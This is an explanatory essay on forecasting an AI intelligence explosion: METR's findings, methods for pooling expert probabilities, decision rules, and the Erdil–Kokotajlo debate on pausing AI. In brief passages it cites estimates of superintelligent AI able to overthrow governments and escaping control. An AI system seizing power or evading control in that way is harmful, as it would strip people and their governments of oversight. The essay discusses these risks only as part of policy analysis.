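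METR's findings come close to triggering that rule. If AI alone made overall progress 1.8 times as fast, Cotra's formula implies that AI multiplied research labour by between three and seven. Someone who holds Redwood's view should now either expect much faster progress or say which step is wrong. For example, AI may have caused less of the acceleration, or experiments may need less labour than Cotra assumes. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The lowest figure that METR said would not surprise it was 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range. Mowshowitz changed his own forecast only slightly, because he had already expected something like a doubling.

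### Why Naam need not give way completely

Naam compared METR's time horizons with the tasks AI does in practice at OpenAI and Google, and found the real tasks were much shorter. His comparison, which he published before METR's report, is useful because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work.

AI that does only short tasks could still speed up research a lot. If a researcher's day consists of 48 ten-minute tasks and AI does 36 of them, she can finish in two hours instead of eight, ignoring the time she spends giving instructions and checking. METR describes Anthropic in roughly this way, with AI speeding up research mainly by assisting people.

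But short tasks do matter for an intelligence explosion, because the process eventually has to run without her. Somebody still has to choose the 48 tasks and notice when one is pointless. Naam can therefore accept METR's estimate of the pace while still doubting that AI will soon do research alone.

His claim that progress showed no sign of speeding up is harder to defend. He would have to prefer the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models, argue that reasoning models explain the change, or dispute the benchmarks. His claim about diminishing returns is easier to defend, because we can't tell from one year at a higher average pace whether returns are shrinking. The time between Anthropic's next few internal models would be a better test. If he is right, those intervals should stop getting shorter even as the models take on longer tasks.

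### Many forecasts from one company's data

Several well-known forecasters moved in the same direction within days of the report, but their shared sources make this weaker evidence of a growing consensus than it may appear. Lifland's new date, Cotra's argument about acceleration and Mowshowitz's article all draw on METR's findings. Benjamin Todd extrapolated a different data series, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. According to Mowshowitz, Todd's extrapolation had Claude leading internal research by mid-2027 and perhaps near-full automation by the end of that year. Kwa started from Anthropic's count of merged code, and Cunningham and colleagues used a productivity figure from Anthropic's engineers.

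These people analysed different numbers in different ways, so an arithmetical mistake by one would not affect the others. But if something about Anthropic misleads all of them, such as a year of unusually lucky research, they will all be wrong. METR is not fully independent of the company's view either. It worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who measure AI's effect on research there. They collected data, carried out analysis and commented on METR's work. METR had good reason to work with them because they knew the data best, but they may also have passed on their own way of interpreting it.

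News coverage further inflates the apparent number of sources. The articles from ETV Bharat, KSL and NDTV share most of their text because all three carried the same Associated Press story. Many researchers surveyed that week would probably have read some version of it, and their answers would have partly reflected METR's estimate.

An organiser interviewing experts about the report should therefore ask each of them what they believed before reading it and which finding changed their mind. She could then ask what they would forecast if METR's estimate were 1.3 instead of 2. If most of them would return to their old dates, their new forecasts depend heavily on that one measurement. Epoch's analysis of public models is a partly separate check, and a similar investigation at OpenAI or Google would be another. If a team with the same access found no acceleration at a company that uses AI just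 as heavily, Lifland would have a good reason to move his date later.

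## Combining, reporting and acting on estimates that disagree

Suppose four experts agree on what they mean by an intelligence explosion, and an organiser asks each how likely one is by 2035. They answer 0.1%, 2%, 20% and 60%. The minister who commissioned the work wants a single figure. The organiser could honestly report 5%, 11% or 20.5%, because the usual rules for combining answers give different results.

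### Three rules for one group

| Rule | Formula for n experts | Result | Result if the lowest answer were 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| Median | The middle answer, or halfway between the middle two | 11% | 11% |
| Geometric mean of odds | g / (1 + g), where g = (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n) and o = p / (1 − p) | 5.0% | 1.6% |

For the last rule, the organiser turns each probability into odds, so 20% becomes 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The four experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0204, 0.25 and 1.5. The fourth root of their product is 0.0526, which is a probability of 5.0%.

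The mean is suitable when the experts hold incompatible theories of AI research, one of them is right, and the organiser has no idea which. Each theory then has a one-in-four chance of being right, so the overall probability is the average of the four answers. This gives the expert with the highest estimate a lot of influence. The 60% alone contributes 15 percentage points, so the mean can't fall below 15% however sure the other three are that nothing will happen.

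The mean also doesn't depend on how the organiser divides up the question. Suppose one expert gives 10% to an explosion before 2030, 10% to one in the 2030s and 80% to neither, while another gives 1%, 49% and 50%. Their mean for an explosion before 2040 is 35%, whether the organiser adds the two periods before or after averaging. The geometric rule, which rescales the pooled results to total 100%, gives 33% if she adds the periods before pooling but 29% if she adds them afterwards.

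The geometric rule has a different advantage, which statisticians call external Bayesianity. It gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before the organiser combines their answers or she updates the combined answer afterwards. Suppose all four agree that a new report was four times as likely to appear if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each expert's odds rise fourfold, and the geometric result is 17% either way. The mean gives 36% if the experts update first and 51% if the organiser updates the combined 20.5% herself.

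But the geometric rule is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the first expert had rounded 0.1% up to 1%, the group's figure would be 8.6%, and if he had rounded it down to zero, the figure would be zero. That sensitivity is useful if he has good reasons for saying 0.1% and harmful if he just meant "very unlikely".

The median limits how much one extreme answer can move the group's figure. If the 60% expert had said 99%, the median would still be 11%. In a small group, though, the median depends heavily on the middle answers. If the 20% expert had said 6%, the median would be 4%.

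The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the mean or the median in two large comparisons on resolved questions. Those were mostly ordinary forecasting questions, so the result is only a weak reason to prefer the geometric mean for experts whose answers differ by a factor of 600. Cooke's performance weights are another option if the organiser can find suitable test questions.

Some forecasters go further and push the combined figure away from 50%, because experts may know different things. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar argue in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that differences in information often explain why people's probabilities differ better than random error does. If two experts have separate reasons to doubt an explosion, someone who knew both reasons should doubt it more than either expert does.

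*Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* tentatively recommends multiplying the average log odds by a factor greater than 1. A factor of 1.5 would lower the group's 5.0% to 1.2%. That would be a mistake if the doubters had all read the same papers, because it would count their shared reasons more than once. AI forecasters often share evidence, as the reactions to METR's report showed.

The choice of rule has already affected a published estimate. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. That figure depends on using the geometric mean, which someone who saw only the 1.6% would not know. Bates argued that simple means are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a reader thought the essay far too confident that the geometric mean was the right choice, and Bates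 replied that it was a sound default but that there was a reasonable argument for simple means too.

### Publishing the spread with the reasons

A combined figure leaves out how far apart the experts are. Four experts who all said 11% would have the same median as these four, but the minister should treat the two groups very differently. She would learn more from a table like this one:

| Answer | Main reason | What would change the expert's mind |
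| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Good research ideas are running out faster than AI can supply them | New internal models keep arriving at shorter intervals |
| 2% | Experiments need chips, and factories can't supply them quickly | Small experiments reliably predict results at large scale |
| 20% | The loop could run away, but the evidence is thin | A company makes three years' progress in one with the same chips |
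| 60% | AI will soon do all the research, and returns will hold up | In 2029, people still have to choose what to work on |

If a laboratory then showed that small experiments were enough, the minister would know that the second expert should change his answer most.

Publishing everything makes selective quotation easy. A lobbyist for AI companies can cite the 0.1% and a campaigner the 60%. Printing a combined figure beside the individual answers helps, as long as the organiser chose the combining rule before she saw the answers. Otherwise she could try all three rules and keep the result she liked. If the results differ as much as they do here, she should print all three.

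### Whether to state probabilities at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such figures, however organisers combine them. Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, is about human extinction, but much of its argument also applies to an intelligence explosion.

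They compare AI with asteroids. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that could end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics, so they can estimate how often a huge one should occur. AI forecasters have neither comparable cases nor a reliable theory, so they rely on personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%.

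A good track record wouldn't show whom to trust about very unlikely dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. They calculate that the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better.

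That number is so high partly because the two forecast different events, which gives luck a large role. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a thousand forecasts of events with true probabilities below 1% would be enough. But nobody has a thousand resolved forecasts of unlikely dangers from AI. The argument therefore holds when one expert says 0.1% and another says one in a million. It is much weaker when they say 20% and 60%, because forecasters make many predictions in that range.

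Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in a liberal democracy, a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a forecaster's guess isn't one. They don't object to academics or companies using these forecasts, and they think forecasts of AI's economic effects could be useful to governments too.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable by letting people see who predicts AI progress accurately, and that they can be used alongside scenarios. That accountability helps more with forecasts of the milestones on the way to an intelligence explosion than with forecasts of the explosion itself.

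Vague words can hide disagreement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Giving numbers reveals such differences, though people can still disagree about what the numbers mean. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

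The third answer is that officials can't avoid probabilities, because every decision implies one. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion to prevent a $20 billion loss is acting as if the loss had less than a 5% chance. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks officials can avoid the judgement by leaving out the number. But it shows only that officials must treat the probability as above or below some threshold, not that anyone knows the probability. It also doesn't answer the political argument, since people who face restrictions can still ask why the government chose one side of the threshold.

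Uncertainty can also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation. They say restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the danger. Aryeh Englander, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, as the newsletter was formerly called, asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable.

### A range in place of a point

An expert who distrusts single figures can give an imprecise probability, which is a range. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who would bet on an event if the odds implied a probability of 1%, would bet against it at 10%, and would refuse both bets in between. This person's probability is somewhere from 1% to 10%. (The essay then asks how to turn the range into a point and argues for the mean, which would be 5.5%. The geometric rule gives 3.2%.)

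*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a CSET paper, recommends a related method that separates randomness from ignorance. Lohn imagines a die with one starred side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four do, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. The difference between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

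Lohn suggests asking experts how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. The three answers must add up to 1. Two experts can both say 25% and mean very different things:

| | Certain that it will happen | Certain that it won't | Don't know | Probability | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
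| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |

The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. The first expert has weighed plenty of evidence and is unlikely to change her mind much, while the second knows almost nothing, so one good study could move his answer a long way. An interviewer can tell them apart by asking how strong the evidence is on each side.

These methods still require choosing a rule for combining estimates. Lohn takes two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their joint Belief is 32%, higher than either expert's, because each adds support and neither offers any evidence against it. If the remainder represents certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Lohn acknowledges that this is an important shortcoming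 and that experts would still be trying to quantify the unknowable.

The main objection to ranges is that they may be too wide to guide a decision. A range covering all four experts runs from 0.1% to 60%, which could justify either ignoring the possibility or treating it as an emergency. The philosopher Adam Elga gave a sharper version of the objection in 2010. In his example, a bookmaker offers two bets on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, while the second wins $15 if it happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5.

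Anyone with a single probability should accept at least one of the bets, since the first is favourable below 60% and the second above 40%. But a person whose range runs from 10% to 80% can reject each bet because some probability in the range makes it unfavourable, and so miss a certain profit. Defenders of ranges reply that a sensible person would consider the two bets together.

A minister could add a cautious rule and judge each plan by the highest probability of disaster in the range. That would produce a decision, but whoever gave the highest estimate would in effect be making it.

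### The probability at which preparing pays

Officials often need to know only whether the probability is above or below the point where their decision would change. Suppose preparing for an intelligence explosion costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units if one came. Preparing is worthwhile if 20 × p is greater than 1, where p is the probability of an intelligence explosion, so the break-even probability is 1/20, or 5%.

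An expert who puts the probability at 20% expects preparation to save 4 units for a cost of 1, and an expert who puts it at 50% expects it to save 10. Both would prepare, even though one probability is two and a half times the other. An expert who puts it at 1% expects to save only 0.2 units, so she would not prepare. More debate between the first two experts would not change their decision, but evidence that raised the third expert's estimate above 5% would change hers.

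For the original group of four, the combining rule now determines whether the combined estimate is above the 5% threshold. The mean and the median are clearly above it, but the geometric mean of odds gives 4.998%. A shortfall that small should not decide anything, and the minister would do better to find out why two of her experts are above the threshold and two below.

Preparation may also cost more or work less well. If it prevents only a share e of the loss L and costs C, the break-even probability is

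C / (e × L).

| Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Break-even probability | Who would prepare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All | 5% | The experts at 20% and 50% |
| 6 | All | 30% | Only the expert at 50% |
| 1 | One fifth | 25% | Only the expert at 50% |
| 3 | One quarter | 60% | None of them |

The two experts who agreed before would disagree if the plan cost six times as much, or if both seriously doubted that it would work. They may also disagree about how well it would work, in which case the one who thinks an explosion more likely can be the one who opposes preparing for it. If the expert at 50% thinks inspectors would prevent only a twentieth of the loss, he expects them to save half a unit and votes against them. The expert at 20% may think they would prevent half of the loss, expect them to save 2 units, and vote in favour.

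Organisers therefore have to ask how much a policy would change the outcome, as well as how likely the outcome is. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrates this with an asteroid on course for Earth. If engineers were sure to deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. Likewise, an expert may give an intelligence explosion a low probability because she expects governments to prevent it. A minister who took her figure as a reason to do nothing would be misusing it.

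The size of the loss can also dominate the calculation. If an official sets it at 20 million units instead of 20, the break-even probability falls to one in 20 million, and almost any expert's probability estimate justifies almost any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes belief in God worthwhile. A break-even calculation is useful only where people roughly agree on the size of the loss.

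### Choosing without a probability

Minimax regret is a rule that uses no probabilities at all. Regret is the difference between the result of a decision and the best result available to someone who knew what would happen. The rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose the government can do nothing, send inspectors into AI companies (which costs 1 and prevents half the loss) or pause AI research (which costs 6 and prevents all of it):

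| | Total cost if an explosion would come | Total cost if none would | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Inspect | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| Pause | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If an explosion would come, pausing is best, and inspecting is 5 units worse. If none would come, doing nothing is best, and inspecting is 1 unit worse. The largest regret from inspecting is therefore 5, which is lower than the largest regret from any other option in the table, so inspecting is the best choice under the rule.

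The rule has two weaknesses. With only two options, such as preparing or not, it always leads to the same choice as assuming a 50% chance of the explosion. The expert at 1% could fairly object that this replaces her estimate with a different one. The rule's choice can also depend on options that nobody wants. If the government rules out "do nothing", the largest regret from pausing falls to 5, and the rule no longer leads to inspecting.

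Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes developed at RAND, starts with a plan instead of a forecast. Analysts list the uncertain factors and use a computer model to test the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of them. They look for what the bad results have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and test it again. They leave probabilities until the end, when they ask how likely the remaining bad conditions would have to be for another plan to be better. When Lempert and his colleagues worked with a water agency in Southern California, they found its plan did badly mainly when several things went wrong together, such as drier weather and reduced supplies from elsewhere.

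For an intelligence explosion, the factors could include the strength of the research feedback, how well companies can hide their AI models, and how long it takes to pass an emergency law. Inspectors would probably do badly when a company runs its best AI model in a data centre abroad. The analysts could add a requirement that data centres report their largest customers, then rerun their own model. Experts who can't agree on the probability of an explosion could then discuss a narrower question, such as how easily a company could evade that requirement.

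A water agency has well-tested models of rivers and reservoirs, but nobody has a trusted model of takeoff. The analysts also decide which cases to include. If they include none in which AI improves faster than parliament can act, a slow plan will look robust because it hasn't been tested against fast improvement.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar idea without a computer model in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Their "no regret" policies include early warning systems, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. People who expect an intelligence explosion could support all of these.

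But they also recommend, more cautiously, promoting competition and the open release of models, although they admit that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. This recommendation fails their own test, because Englander had asked for policies that also help if the risk turns out to be high, and this one might make things worse in that case.

### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

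In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. By Patel's account, Erdil put the probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

Erdil said his main disagreement with Kokotajlo was over whether better software alone, without more chips, could bring something like ten years' progress in six months. He gave this a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years because he thought the evidence was too thin to justify a higher estimate. Kokotajlo thought that AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot.

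Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed on. Both thought either probability was high enough to require a serious plan, which nobody yet has. They also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a global treaty. These steps require fairly little sacrifice, so someone who puts the probability at 20% and someone who puts it above 50% can both support them, like the two experts in the break-even example.

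They still disagree about a pause. One section of the discussion is headed "Why Ege thinks it's too early to pause", and the page's subtitle, a quotation from the discussion, gives one argument for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes on behalf of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to race regardless, the project would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

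The invented costs in the regret table show how their forecasts could lead to this split. With those costs, doing nothing has the lowest average cost at probabilities below 10%, inspecting between 10% and 50%, and pausing above 50%. Erdil would choose inspectors and Kokotajlo a pause, but both would prefer inspectors to doing nothing.

Their forecasts may not be the only reason. According to Patel, they also disagreed about how well future AI systems would treat people, and how reassuring it is that today's systems mostly seem nice. That affects the size of the loss. If the loss in the table were 40 instead of 20, pausing would be the best choice above 25%, and Erdil would be close to recommending it without changing his forecast much. If the loss were 10, pausing would never be better than inspecting, even for someone certain that an explosion was coming.

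People can also mean different things by a pause. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. He wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Because this pause has a specific purpose and a condition for ending, it might have fewer drawbacks than an open-ended one and be worthwhile at a lower probability.

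Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts before there is clear evidence of harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. A compulsory pause would meet at least the first condition. In a break-even calculation, this amounts to counting the loss of liberty against the pause.

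Forecasters could agree on every probability and still disagree about what a pause would sacrifice and achieve. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't learn from American models and research. It concludes that restricting American companies' chips or their use of automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. If both are right, a short American pause would give up less of the lead than many people fear, but would not achieve what the AI Futures Project wants without a deal with China. Erdil could therefore adopt Kokotajlo's forecast and still have a reason to oppose a pause until such a deal looked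 possible.
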